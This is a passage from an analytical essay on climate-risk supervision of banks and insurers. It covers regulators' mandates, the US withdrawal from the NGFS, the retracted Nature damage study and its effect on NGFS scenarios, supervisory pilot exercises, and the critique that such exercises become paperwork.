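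Schmedders and van der Ploeg come close to conceding that climate exercises exceed a prudential supervisor's mandate. They call climate regulation in finance worthwhile because it can help prevent irreversible climate outcomes, which is an environmental aim. They do say that it should accompany proper climate legislation, and that financial rules could make officials more accountable for their decisions. That may be good policy, but they don't show that a supervisor has the legal authority to pursue it, and they don't address what the next president might do.

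The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) gives a more convincing answer, because it has refused to do what Cochrane accuses regulators of doing. Of the 59 responses to its 2025 consultation, 20 complained that it had neglected "double materiality", the idea that a firm should assess its own effect on the climate as well as the climate's effect on its finances. The PRA acknowledged the range of views and pointed to its primary objectives. The law firm HFW, in *PRA publishes its final updated supervisory statement on managing climate-related risks*, takes this to mean that such assessments fall outside a prudential regulator's role. So an insurer that finances coal mines has to tell the PRA how much it might lose on them, but doesn't have to report the coal's effect on the atmosphere.

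The mandate objection is largely American. According to the PRA, none of the 59 respondents to its consultation challenged the case for acting. Firms may be reluctant to tell their own supervisor that it is exceeding its powers, but 20 respondents said it should go further.

A supervisor who privately wants to shut down the coal industry may still be right that a particular coal loan is dangerous. It is more useful to ask whether a measure would make sense if the firm's lending had no effect on the climate than to ask about the supervisor's motives. Harbour's flood calculation would still make sense, and so would extra capital for mortgages in places that keep flooding.

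Some newer proposals are harder to defend as prudential. The NGFS's 2026 guide justifies its proposed buffer on high-emitting loans by the danger that a sudden policy change would hit many banks at once, which is a prudential reason. But De Meulemeester reports that the guide also suggests supervisors could adjust loan-to-value limits and down-payment requirements for green assets such as low-emission vehicles, alongside tax incentives and public outreach. A loan-to-value limit protects the lender if the collateral loses value. Being clean doesn't make an electric car better collateral, so letting buyers borrow more against one looks like industrial policy unless the loans turn out to be safer. Cochrane's suspicion seems justified there. The guide does tell central banks to stay within their own legal frameworks, and Alberto Casillas of the Bank of Spain, a co-chair of the group behind it,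 called it a "roadmap" and not a uniform template.

### The American withdrawal

The Federal Reserve announced on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, that it had left the NGFS. Its only stated reason was that the network's work had "increasingly broadened in scope" and now covered issues outside the Board's statutory mandate (Federal Reserve, 2025). Five governors voted to leave and two abstained (Yung, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) followed on 21 January and also cited its mandate (Mayer Brown, 2025).

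The remark about scope was accurate, since the NGFS began with climate and later moved on to nature. De Meulemeester (2026) reported in *NGFS widens nature risk research as central banks grapple with biodiversity threats* that in September 2026 it was planning more research on biodiversity loss and looking for nature scientists to help with the modelling. But members don't have to adopt all of the NGFS's research agenda. The PRA, which has stayed close to the NGFS, declined to set any expectations on nature risk in 2025, although 16 respondents raised its absence.

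US regulators then moved to withdraw the climate principles that the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had issued jointly in October 2023. The principles applied to institutions with over $100 billion in assets and covered governance, strategy, risk limits, data and scenario analysis. The OCC withdrew from them in March 2025, and Federal Reserve staff recommended in October that the Board do the same. In *Rescission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management*, Van Der Weide, Sahni and colleagues (2025) argued that the principles were unnecessary because other rules already required banks to manage every material risk, and that they "may be distracting" large institutions from material risks.

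The staff gave no example of a bank that had been distracted, and the claim doesn't appear in the public announcement two weeks later, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce withdrawal of principles for climate-related financial risk management* (2025). There the agencies said only that existing standards were enough and that banks should consider all material financial risks, including emerging ones.

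The agencies cited their mandate as the reason for leaving the NGFS, but said they dropped the principles because they were redundant. American examiners can still ask a large bank about its flood losses if those losses are material. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had taken much the same position. According to American Banker's *Basel Committee resists US pressure to downplay climate risk*, he said that the Fed had no mandate to foster an energy transition and only "very limited" powers to make sure that banks understood and could manage the risks.

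The argument now depends on which risks count as material, and the Federal Reserve has made materiality central to its supervision generally. Xiao (2026) reported in January, in *Fed pivots to material risk*, that the Fed would prioritise the risks that matter most, but that these could be hard to identify. Euro area supervisors have continued as before. The European Central Bank updated its good practices for climate and nature risk in May 2026, and Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB updates good practices for climate and nature related risk management* (2026) describes how the ECB points smaller banks to simpler methods and public tools.

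The Basel Committee has members on both sides of this debate and has settled on a narrower approach. According to Inside Climate News' *Policy Experts Fear Laxer Climate Rules Could Leave U.S. Markets Open*, its oversight body decided in May 2025 to make climate disclosures voluntary and focus future work on extreme weather. ESG Today's *Basel Committee Releases Voluntary Framework for Banks’ Disclosure of Climate Risks* attributes the voluntary status to American pressure. A few weeks before the decision, the committee's chair, Erik Thedéen, had conceded that disagreements limited what global standards could cover.

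The Basel Committee agreed in November 2025 to further analysis of extreme weather (Basel Committee, 2025) and approved a workplan the following May. The work will cover how banks manage physical risk and how far insurance protects them. It leaves out carbon prices and stranded oil fields, where the suspicion of back-door climate policy is strongest. It also covers the departure of insurers, the one danger that Waller found fairly compelling.

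### What the law settles

From January 2027, Article 45a of Solvency II will explicitly require EU insurers to carry out climate analysis. Cochrane objects on democratic grounds that regulators are doing what legislatures refused to do, but in this case the legislature itself imposed the duty. Someone can still think the duty is a waste of effort, but a supervisor who enforces it isn't exceeding its mandate. The duty only requires insurers to analyse their own risks, and it doesn't authorise anyone to steer lending towards wind farms.

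In Britain and the United States, the mandate for climate supervision is implied. Supervisors infer that their general duty to keep firms safe and sound covers climate losses. The PRA and the Federal Reserve both expect firms to manage every material financial risk, and both decline to run climate policy. Yet the PRA published detailed climate expectations in December 2025, less than two months after the American agencies had withdrawn theirs. This mandate allows either course, so the difference doesn't come from the law. The PRA thinks climate risk is difficult enough, and firms' progress since 2019 uneven enough, to need separate guidance, while the American agencies think their ordinary standards are sufficient.

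An implied mandate is also easier to reverse than an explicit one. Five members of the Federal Reserve Board voted to leave the NGFS, and a later board could rejoin under the same statute. A bank that spent money on climate models in 2023 because of the interagency principles saw those principles withdrawn two years later. Only an amending law can remove an explicit duty, which protects supervisors from a change of government but also makes a bad requirement harder to drop.

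Even the EU's explicit duty applies only where the risk is material, so insurers and their supervisors will still have to argue over whether it is material at each firm.

### What would settle materiality

Waller's evidence on disasters comes from past events, when most damaged homes presumably still had insurance. It is harder to apply to a lender whose customers have lost theirs. Researchers could compare small banks' loan losses after similar floods or fires in places where insurers had already withdrawn and places where they had stayed. If losses were about equal, Waller's view would look right even for local banks. If they were several times higher without insurance, as in the invented valley, his view would hold only for large banks. The Basel Committee's work on insurance could help with this comparison if supervisors share the data.

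For large banks, supervisors could model a sudden insurance withdrawal across the most exposed states and compare the losses with the $98.8 billion in property loan losses projected in the 2022 stress test. If the modeled losses were much smaller, the ordinary stress test would already cover the danger. The Federal Reserve attempted part of this in its 2023 pilot exercise. Supervisors would also need to publish how much of each bank's lending ties it to a particular property or borrower for more than five years, instead of an average repricing figure.

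Market prices are harder to interpret. Waller cites research by Acharya, Johnson and colleagues finding that investors have priced heat stress into bonds and shares since about 2013, and work by Meisenzahl finding that banks have reduced lending in areas more affected by climate change. He reasonably concludes that this makes a sudden repricing less likely, but banks that cut their lending evidently thought the risk was large enough to act on. A better test would be how far house prices fall when an insurer announces that it is leaving an area. A small drop would suggest that buyers had already allowed for the danger.

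The split between the United States and Europe allows a rough test of whether climate work crowds out attention to other risks. Large American banks have had no separate climate principles since October 2025, while British and euro-area banks still have detailed guidance. By comparing similar banks, supervisors could see whether the American ones now find problems with interest rates or cyber security sooner, and whether they still know which of their mortgaged properties are likely to flood.

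## What the retracted damage study and the pilot exercises show about the numbers

Comparing American and European banks would take years, but the loss estimates have already had an unplanned test. In November 2024 the NGFS based its new estimates of physical damage on a study in *Nature*, which the researchers retracted 13 months later.

### How the loss tripled

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published *The economic commitment of climate change* in April 2024. They compared economic growth with changes in the weather in regions around the world, and from this projected that climate change would cut incomes by 19%, or $38 trillion a year, by 2049. By the end of 2025 the paper had more than 300,000 views and 168 citations, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks retracted research.

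The NGFS adopted the study's damage function for Phase V. NGFS (2024) reported that the loss of world output in 2050 had risen from 2% to 7% in the Net Zero 2050 scenario, and from 5% to 15% in the Current Policies scenario. The previous function, by Kalkuhl and Wenz, used only average temperature. The new one also used temperature variability, annual rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain.

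Those extra variables explain little of the rise. Most of it comes from persistence, the assumption that a change in the climate goes on lowering growth for up to ten years. Cut down to temperature alone, the study's equation looks like this:

$$g_t = \beta_0\,\Delta T_t + \beta_1\,\Delta T_{t-1} + \dots + \beta_{10}\,\Delta T_{t-10}$$

$g_t$ is the effect of temperature on growth in year $t$, and $\Delta T_t$ is the change in temperature that year. Each $\beta$ measures how strongly a temperature change a given number of years earlier affects growth in year $t$.

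Suppose a region warms by 0.1 °C and stays at the new temperature. Growth is 0.10 percentage points below normal in the first year, 0.09 points below in the second, and so on until it returns to normal after ten years. Output then stays 0.55% lower than it would have been without the warming. A researcher who looked only at the first year would have found a loss of 0.10%. The number of past years included in the equation can therefore affect the estimated loss more than anything else in it.

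When the NGFS adopted the new function in Phase V, it also switched to median assumptions about damage and temperature. In earlier phases it had used adverse assumptions, though not consistently across scenarios, because it thought the old function more likely to understate losses than to overstate them. The switch to median assumptions lowered the estimated loss, so the new function alone would have raised it by more than the published figures suggest. A bank that put 5% and 15% side by side in a board paper was comparing the old function under adverse assumptions with the new one under median assumptions.

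In Phase V, the carbon price needed in 2035 to reach net zero by 2050 also rose by about $50, to around $300 a tonne. This increase had a different cause, governments' delay in cutting emissions, which meant they would now need stricter policies to meet the same target.

### One country's data

In the first of two critiques, published in *Nature* on 6 August 2025, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang noted that the projected loss for 2100, 62% of world output, was about three times larger than similar earlier estimates. They traced the difference to anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. When they removed that country and changed nothing else, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100.

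Uzbekistan produces only about a thousandth of the world's output, but it can have such an effect because a regression minimizes squared errors, which lets a few extreme values outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Suppose the model predicts that a region will grow by 4%. If the records show growth of 8%, the region pulls the fitted line up slightly. If they show a fall of 76%, perhaps because a statistics office changed its prices or units, the region pulls the line down 20 times as hard. If the weather happened to be unusual in the same years, the fall will appear in the results as an effect of the weather.

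This was a large error, but it wasn't false precision, because writing "about 20%" instead of 19% would have made no difference. Applying the correction in rough proportion to the NGFS's figure for Current Policies would reduce the loss in 2050 from 14.8% to under 5%, about the same as in Phase IV.

Kotz and his colleagues had given a likely range of 11% to 29% for mid-century, and 6% lies well outside it. A statistical range covers the scatter in the data but not errors in the records themselves. The IPCC allowed for this kind of error when it gave its models' 90% range only about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value.

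### How much twenty regions can tell a statistician

Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and PIK, published the other critique in *Matters Arising* a week later (Schötz, 2025). Schötz examined how much information the whole dataset contained and did not address the Uzbek data.

Most earlier studies had one growth figure for each country in each year. Kotz and his colleagues divided countries into an average of about 20 regions each, which gave them roughly ten times as many observations. More observations normally justify a narrower range, but if a country's 20 regions always grew at the same rate, data from all of them would be no more informative than data from one.

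Schötz checked how close the data came to that extreme by looking at the residuals, the part of each region's growth that the model leaves unexplained. A banking crisis, for example, lowers growth in every region of a country regardless of the weather. He found an average correlation of 0.65 between the residuals of regions in the same country, across more than 26,000 pairs. The average was 0.76 within the United States and 0.79 within China. It was about zero between different countries, although it was 0.30 for pairs of EU countries.

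Kotz and his colleagues allowed for correlation between years in the same region, though there was almost none, and ignored the strong correlation between regions.

A standard formula shows what this does to the evidence. For $n$ regions in a country, the number of independent regions that would carry the same information is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\rho\,\rho_x}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the residuals, and $\rho_x$ is the correlation between regions in the climate variable itself. If a hot year is equally hot everywhere in the country, $\rho_x$ is 1. With 20 regions and a $\rho$ of 0.65, the denominator is then 13.35, so the 20 regions provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. They provide more if the climate variable differs between regions, because comparing a wet region with a dry one in the same year removes the shared effect of the banking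 crisis. The table applies the formula to several cases, using textbook results for a simple regression rather than Schötz's own calculations.

| Correlation of the climate variable within the country | Independent regions that 20 are worth | How many times too narrow the range is if the researcher ignores the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the same everywhere) | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
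| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 20 | 1.0 (correct as it stands) |

Annual temperature probably belongs near the top of the table, since a hot year tends to cover a whole country unless the country is very large. Extreme daily rain belongs lower down. This fits Schötz's finding that average temperature, the most important variable in the study, no longer had a statistically significant effect after he corrected the ranges.

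A wider margin of error can change what a reader concludes. A loss of 19% with a margin of 9 points either way looks like solid evidence of harm. If the true margin is 2.7 times wider, or 24 points, the range runs from a loss of 43% to a gain of 5%.

Schötz then tested the ten years of lagged effects. Once he allowed for the correlation, the usual tests selected an equation with far fewer past years, and some selected one with no climate variables at all. Adding every climate variable with all its lags had only raised the share of growth the model explained from 25.5% to 29.1%. The weak support for long lags matters more to the NGFS than the width of the range, because persistence was the main reason its loss estimates had gone up. Kotz and his colleagues had also reported that the damage under high and low emissions would become clearly distinguishable in 2049, but in Schötz's version that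 doesn't happen before 2100.

Schötz showed that this method, applied to this dataset, can't distinguish a large loss from a small gain. That doesn't mean warming does little damage, since a large loss is still within the range. Of everything that has come out about the NGFS figures, this is the clearest case of false precision in the strict sense, because the range around the central estimate was much too narrow even though the estimate itself may well be right.

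### The revision and the retraction

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz broadly accepted the criticisms. They corrected the Uzbek data, changed their method and posted a new version in August 2025. The projected loss after 26 years fell only from 19% to 17%. The range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%, according to the retraction notice, and the probability that damage under high and low emissions would diverge by 2050 fell from 99% to 90%. The researchers judged these changes "too substantial for a correction" and retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They said they would submit the new version for peer review.

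Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang left Uzbekistan out and estimated damage of 6% of world output. Kotz and his colleagues repaired Uzbekistan's data, adjusted the method and got 17%. Both are reasonable ways to handle faulty records, yet the results differ by 11 percentage points. A supervisor should probably learn more from that difference than from either estimate.

Schötz wasn't satisfied with the revision either. He told Retraction Watch that it allowed for correlation between nearby places but "still ignores many strong correlations" between places further apart. The researchers replied that the correlations they had left out "decayed with distance".

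Schötz seems to have the stronger argument on this point, at least in the original data. For regions of the same country, he found a correlation of 0.65 within 1,000 kilometres of each other and 0.66 further apart. For regions within 1,000 kilometres but on opposite sides of a border, the correlation was only 0.17. Belonging to the same national economy evidently matters much more than distance. A correction that fades with distance would wrongly treat California and New York as nearly independent. The revised range of 6% to 31% is therefore probably still too narrow.

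The episode also gives some support to defenders of scenario analysis. Kotz and his colleagues had published their data and code, which Schötz used to rerun their analysis. Outsiders found two serious faults within 16 months of publication, and the team conceded most of the criticism.

### What stayed in use

The NGFS was slower to react to the wider range than to the change in the central figure. After the critiques appeared, it put a notice on its Phase V page saying that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". That was true of the central figure, which fell from 19% to 17%, but it did not account for the wider range, which a user would most want to know about when deciding how far to trust the figure.

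On the day of the retraction, the NGFS published a statement that described both critiques and asked users to take the retraction into account, but it did not withdraw Phase V. The affected outputs are the "physical" and "combined" results from the NiGEM economic model, the REMIND-MAgPIE runs that include physical damage, and the national loss figures labelled "Kotz-Wenz". Results for transition risk alone are unaffected, as are the flood and storm estimates, which the NGFS had carried over from Phase IV, and the separate short-term scenarios.

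The retraction doesn't affect the £45 million flood loss at Harbour Mutual, the invented insurer, because that figure came from a vendor's catastrophe model and doesn't depend on the damage function. The insurer's analysts need to recalculate its £14 million bond loss only if they took interest rates from the combined run in the NiGEM results rather than the transition-only run.

As critics complain, the NGFS left the damage estimates in its Phase V scenarios in circulation after the study behind them was retracted. In February 2026, Tina Emambakhsh, a financial stability expert at the European Central Bank who was giving her own views, still presented Phase V as the current long-term set in *NGFS Scenarios In Action*, a Global Credit Data webinar for banks. The NGFS can fairly answer that withdrawing the whole release would have taken away a lot of sound material, but it could have removed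 only the affected columns.

Banks can go back to the Phase IV results, which don't rely on the retracted study, but the NGFS itself had said that the older damage function behind them probably understated losses. A bank has therefore had to choose between the 5% loss from Phase IV and the 15% loss based on the retracted study.

The NGFS promised an updated method in Phase VI, which was not yet on its publications list in late October. Its strategy, *From Principles to Practice* (July 2026), says that Phase VI will include a better assessment of physical risk, but names no damage function to replace the old one. It leaves possible revisions to the modelling framework for Phase VII.

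PIK, the institute behind the retracted study, is also helping to build the new scenarios. Its project page *NGFS VI (BdF)* lists the work as running from January to December 2026 with funding from the Banque de France, and describes the update mostly in terms of usability and smoother production. *NGFS VI*, PIK's page for a parallel project funded by the ClimateWorks Foundation, puts further improvements to the framework in 2027. PIK's role is not improper, since it runs one of the three main models and one of the two critiques came from a PIK researcher. But it is a good reason to have the independent scientific advisory committee that the NGFS has now set up. That committee ought to include someone who tests whether results change when a single country, such as Uzbekistan, is left out.

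Economists continue to estimate damage from regional data, often by adding the same annual warming to every day of the year, which misses differences between seasons. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, November 2026) corrects for this using growth in 1,659 regions. The correction lowers annual growth at mid-century by a further 0.052 percentage points (range 0.015 to 0.088), which would come to about 1.3% of output over 25 years (range 0.4% to 2.2%). It adds about 16% to the damage, and the top of its range is nearly six times the bottom. Schötz's question about regions of the same country applies to any estimate based on regional data.

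The NGFS could run two simple checks on Phase VI. It could publish the loss in 2050 with each country left out in turn, and calculate the range with all the regions of a country treated as one group. If the loss stayed between, say, 8% and 15% in both checks, critics who call the figure uninformative would have to concede part of their case. If it ranged from a small gain to a 30% loss, supervisors would have little justification for showing it as a single line on a chart.

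### Six banks and a hurricane

The damage function is only one step in the calculation. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England have each examined the later steps by giving a group of firms the same scenarios and collecting their answers.

In 2023 the Federal Reserve ran a pilot with the six largest American banks: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. For physical risk, each bank estimated what a severe hurricane in the Northeast would do to its loans on homes and commercial property. A harsher version assumed a rarer storm and no insurance. Each bank also chose a second disaster relevant to its business. For transition risk, the banks compared two NGFS scenarios, Current Policies and Net Zero 2050, over ten years. They reported how much more likely borrowers were to default, and how much of each defaulted loan they would lose. The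 results had no effect on the banks' capital requirements.

The Federal Reserve's summary, published in May 2024, gave aggregate results and no figures for named banks. The banks took different approaches, and they struggled to find data on what buildings were made of, which ones had insurance, and how corporate borrowers planned to adapt. They often turned to outside vendors for the missing data and models.

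Those gaps affect the numbers directly. In the invented example of the valley bank, the loss on a flooded mortgage was 10% with insurance and 40% without. A lender that doesn't know which of its borrowers have insurance can't tell which figure applies to a given mortgage, however good its hurricane model is. It can still calculate a total loss to the nearest thousand dollars by buying a vendor's assumption about how many homeowners are insured.

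If all six banks report similar losses, the agreement may reassure a supervisor more than it should, because banks that buy from the same vendor share its errors. If the banks' errors had the same correlation of 0.65 that Schötz found between regions, the six estimates together would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Vendors also don't usually publish their code. Schötz could rerun the *Nature* study from public files, but a bank that licenses a flood model generally has to trust the vendor's testing.

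Differences between banks' reported losses are equally hard to interpret. One bank may report twice the loss of another because it lends more on the coast or because its model estimates higher losses for the same loans. Suppose real differences between banks and differences between their methods are about equally large, and errors are independent. Then the bank with the higher reported loss is actually the riskier of the two about 75% of the time. If the differences in method are twice as large as the real ones, that falls to about 65%, compared with 50% by chance. A supervisor could use a ranking that is right 75% of the time to decide which bank to examine first, but not to set capital requirements.

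### An average over thirty years

The Bank of England had run a larger exercise in 2021 and 2022, covering the biggest British banks and insurers over a 30-year horizon. Its main finding was that climate losses would reduce firms' annual profits by about 10% to 15% on average. The Bank concluded that firms could bear the costs, which would be lowest with early action. It also found that the quality of firms' work varied a great deal and that they lacked much of the data they needed. It did not use the results to set capital requirements.

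The "10% to 15%" range summarises the firms' central answers. It can't be a range of uncertainty, because it is much narrower than the uncertainty in almost any step that produced it. An average drag on profits is also a poor guide to whether a firm would survive. A loss of 12% of annual profits for 30 years adds up to 3.6 years' profit. Shareholders would be unhappy if that loss were spread evenly, but many banks would need new capital if it all arrived in one year. The average is the same in both cases, so the figure gives a prudential supervisor very little information, even if every bank calculated its part correctly.

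The exercise was useful mainly because the Bank learned which firms could do the work and which data nobody had. Those findings didn't depend on whether the right number was 12% or 30%.

### Doing the sum for everyone

A supervisor can remove differences in method by doing the whole calculation itself, as the European Central Bank does in what it calls a top-down exercise. Emambakhsh's slides for Global Credit Data describe one that covers about 2.3 million firms and 1,600 banks. Since the ECB uses the same model for every bank, a difference between two banks' results reflects their loans or the data about them.

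A mistake in the model would affect all 1,600 banks, and nobody could detect it from the results. The number of firms also makes the results look more detailed than the inputs are. The difficulties listed in the slides include NGFS projections that mostly cover whole regions, with only some for countries or industries, and the many private firms that don't disclose their emissions. The ECB's staff fill the gaps with statistical estimates and their own models. They also give each firm a hazard score based on its address, which adds real information because a factory by a river faces different hazards from one on a hill. But the economic shock applied to both factories still comes from dividing up a regional figure.

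Emambakhsh advises users to concentrate on "relative impacts and risk drivers, not point forecasts". This is good advice for comparing banks assessed with the same model. It is less safe for comparing physical damage in two NGFS scenarios in 2050, because Schötz found no clear difference in that comparison before 2100. Physics gives a strong reason to expect less damage with less warming, but the retracted study didn't measure how much less.

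Estimates can differ more between providers than between scenarios, as the fourfold gap between Ortec Finance's and the NGFS's figures for 2100 suggests. The NGFS's figure for 2050 under its Current Policies scenario tripled between two releases. A pension fund could therefore have reported a far larger climate risk on the same investments after switching providers or using the newer release.

Some of these differences are legitimate because the questions differ. In one of the NGFS's short-term scenarios, Disasters and Policy Stagnation, a run of extreme weather cuts EU output by almost 5% in 2026 and African output by 12.5%. The long-term scenarios show a gradual loss on a median path, so they would never produce such a year. A bank that wants to know whether it would survive the next few years should use the short-term set.

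Nobody can tell from the published exercises how much of the spread between firms comes from method alone. Supervisors could find out fairly cheaply by inventing a portfolio of a few thousand mortgages, with addresses, insurance details and loan sizes, and asking ten banks to estimate its losses from the same specified hurricane. The European Banking Authority already has banks apply their ordinary risk models to common portfolios for this purpose. If the ten estimates were within about 30% of each other, and the banks had used several different vendors, the objection that physical-risk figures are falsely precise would be much weaker for short horizons. If the highest estimate were ten times the lowest, a supervisor could not justify using any of them to set a capital requirement.

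## Whether the exercises change decisions or become paperwork

Even if ten banks agreed on the losses from the same hurricane, they might go on lending exactly as before. The ritual objection is that a firm can complete a required exercise, document it and get its board's approval without changing any decision, yet the exercise still reassures people. A board that feels it has dealt with flood risk may stop looking for it, and so may its supervisor, which would do more harm than the wasted money.

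This objection would remain even if the numbers were better. The directors of Harbour Mutual, the invented insurer, could read a perfectly accurate account of the £45 million gap above their reinsurance and then renew the same contract without discussing it.

### Power's theory of defensive risk management

Most of the theory comes from Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics. *The Audit Society* describes how political demands for accountability helped spread auditing from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) distinguishes primary from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are badly wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result.

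Power thinks organisations put more and more of their effort into secondary risk. One of his examples is the university reference, which has become so bland that employers pay consultants to check candidates instead. It is rational for everyone involved to avoid blame, so he doubts that any one organisation can stop.

A risk manager at an insurer is in the same position. The primary risk is flood claims the firm can't pay, and the secondary risk is that a supervisor criticises the firm's ORSA. A longer report with more scenarios and caveats protects the risk manager from criticism, but it helps policyholders only if the firm then buys reinsurance or changes its prices.

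In the same lecture, Power values scenario analysis for helping people imagine alternatives to the present, though not for prediction. Supervisors defend it in similar terms. But Power wants organisations to experiment rather than comply, and a mandatory exercise makes experimenting difficult.

The lecture offers examples rather than measurements, and Power's later work is more careful. His 2016 essay in Risk&Regulation, *Artefacts of risk management*, separates "riskwork", managing a danger, from "auditwork", producing records that let others check that work. A surgeon's checklist does both, since it prevents mistakes during the operation and helps an investigator reconstruct it afterwards. Power treats whether auditwork crowds out riskwork as an empirical question.

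Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, tries to explain why these practices keep growing despite so much criticism. He argues that people who repeatedly produce records come to treat them as facts, even when they know how much the records leave out, and then extend record-keeping to new areas. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents this model as a late answer to critics of his original thesis.

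The same process can be useful. Power repeats an older observation that the cost of patient care was only an idea among health economists until accountants began to measure it. A climate chapter in an ORSA might do the same for flood risk, because once the report has a line for losses above the reinsurance limit, somebody has to explain that line every year.

### What would count as evidence of ritual

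An unchanged decision doesn't prove that the exercise was paperwork. Suppose Harbour asks for a quote for cover above £150 million, finds it too expensive and declines. To an outsider, this looks the same as never having asked. Other firms may correctly conclude from the analysis that nothing needs to change.

The evidence has to come from comparing many firms. If insurers whose analysis revealed a gap are no more likely to buy cover than those whose analysis didn't, the analysis probably isn't affecting what they buy. The exercises may also have become paperwork if firms with very different exposures produce nearly identical reports, if underwriters have never seen the results, or if directors become more confident whatever the results are.

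In its *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021), EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, counts a risk as material if ignoring it could influence the decisions or judgement of an insurer's board and relevant staff. An insurer that calls its flood risk material has therefore accepted that the risk could affect a decision, so its supervisor can reasonably ask which one.

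### The insurers' objections

Insurers were already objecting that climate scenario exercises could become paperwork before most of them had done one. AMICE, which represents Europe's mutual and cooperative insurers, responded to EIOPA's draft opinion in January 2021. Its *Consultation on draft supervisory opinion on the use of climate change risk* (2021) argues that the costs outweigh the benefits when the work is out of proportion to an insurer's risks or looks beyond its business plans. Most insurers plan no more than 10 years ahead, and AMICE called any longer quantitative outlook "pure speculation". EIOPA's final opinion gave 80 years as an example of a long-term horizon.

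AMICE also cited a French climate exercise in which it could not "find any value". It warned that a fixed requirement might create "tunnel vision", causing insurers to miss other dangers. It also warned that exercises done only for compliance could provide a "false feeling of control", which is very close to Power's theory.

Insurers also complain about ownership of the ORSA, which is supposed to be the insurer's own assessment. In *Insurers raise concerns about aspects of EIOPA’s climate change ORSA guidance* (2022), Insurance Europe objects that even optional guidance can become a de facto standard, because supervisors may ask any insurer that departs from it to explain why. An insurer that follows the guidance only to avoid having to explain itself is managing the secondary risk of being questioned by its supervisor, rather than its climate risk.

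Small firms have more reason to object because much of the cost is fixed. If an exercise costs €150,000 in staff time and vendor fees, an insurer that collects €30 million in annual premiums spends 0.5% of them on it. An insurer that collects €3 billion could spend ten times as much and still use only 0.05% of its premiums. If the small insurer sells only legal-expenses cover, it will probably learn nothing from the exercise.

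AMICE's members would bear these costs, so its estimate of them is hardly neutral, and it gave no figures. AMICE is only partly right that insurers already capture climate change through their claims data. Rising claims would lead Harbour to raise its premiums, but they wouldn't reveal the gap in its reinsurance until a flood had cost more than £150 million. EIOPA's opinion warns insurers not to dismiss physical risk just because reinsurance covers it today.

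AMICE also asked that climate scenarios in the ORSA not lead to higher capital requirements. This doesn't contradict its stated fear that the exercises will become paperwork, because insurers could still act on the results by changing prices or reinsurance. But an exercise that can never affect capital is easier to ignore.

Insurers also might not do the work unprompted. EIOPA cited a survey in which 72% of insurers expected climate change to affect their business, but only about 15% to 20% were adopting or planning to adopt the main international recommendations on climate disclosure.

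### The claim that everyone is performing

Jessica Weinkle's *Performing Climate Risks to Financial Stability* is more hostile. Writing the week after the Federal Reserve published its pilot results, Weinkle argued that supervisors and financial firms are "performing" climate risk. Sociologists use the word when a model helps create what it describes. Weinkle's example is the Gaussian copula, a family of formulas that banks used to estimate investment losses before the 2008 crisis. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears found that analysts knew it was inaccurate but used it because everyone else did, and it also helped them satisfy auditors and regulators.

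Weinkle thinks climate scenarios play a similar part. The banks in the Federal Reserve's pilot hired modelling consultants, Michael Bloomberg's philanthropy funds the NGFS scenarios, and two US senators cited insurers' own climate models as evidence of a coming crisis. As evidence that insurers aren't sincere, Weinkle quotes second-hand testimony from the climate scientist Judith Curry. She told a Senate committee in 2023 that industry leaders, whom she didn't name, privately admit to ignoring climate change because 90% of property and casualty policies last 12 months.

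Weinkle's most striking example works against the ritual objection, which is that the exercises change too little. In 2006 a vendor released a new hurricane model that allowed for climate change. When parts of the industry made it their standard, insurers suddenly needed another $86 billion to satisfy rating agencies. Weinkle's own complaint seems to be that doubtful models change too much. The two complaints can't both be true of the same exercise, though they could be true of different ones.

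Supervisors could be treating the exercises as a formality too. Berman DeMenno (2022), in *Environmental sustainability and financial stability*, compared climate stress testing at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve and concluded that its benefits were "largely unrealized". The article cites a 2020 survey of 27 regulators and central banks, in which 92% were talking to interested parties and 89% were doing research, but only 41% were issuing guidance to firms. This is weak evidence that supervisors were treating the work as a formality, because most of them had only just started.

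### What insurers have changed

A firm can include climate scenarios in its reports, improve its methods, or change its decisions about underwriting, pricing, investment and capital. Supervisors have much better evidence on reports and methods than on decisions.

Far more ORSAs now include climate scenarios. In 2021 EIOPA found that fewer than 13% of the ORSAs it sampled referred to them. That figure was an upper limit, because many countries had counted reports that assessed or mentioned climate risk without using a scenario. When EIOPA looked again in 2024, most of the insurers it examined included scenarios. EIOPA's *Public Statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) calls this "a clear and very positive shift".

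The second sample covered about 85% of the European market but only about 26% of insurers, so the average insurer in it was roughly 16 times the size of the average one left out. EIOPA didn't say what share of the sample it meant by "most". If it was just over half, EIOPA had confirmed the use of scenarios at little more than 13% of all insurers. The true share may be much higher, and the big firms hold most of the policies. But EIOPA looked at too few small insurers to settle AMICE's complaint about them.

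The number of reports with scenarios would also rise if the exercise were a ritual. EIOPA asked national supervisors to expect scenarios, and insurers supplied them.

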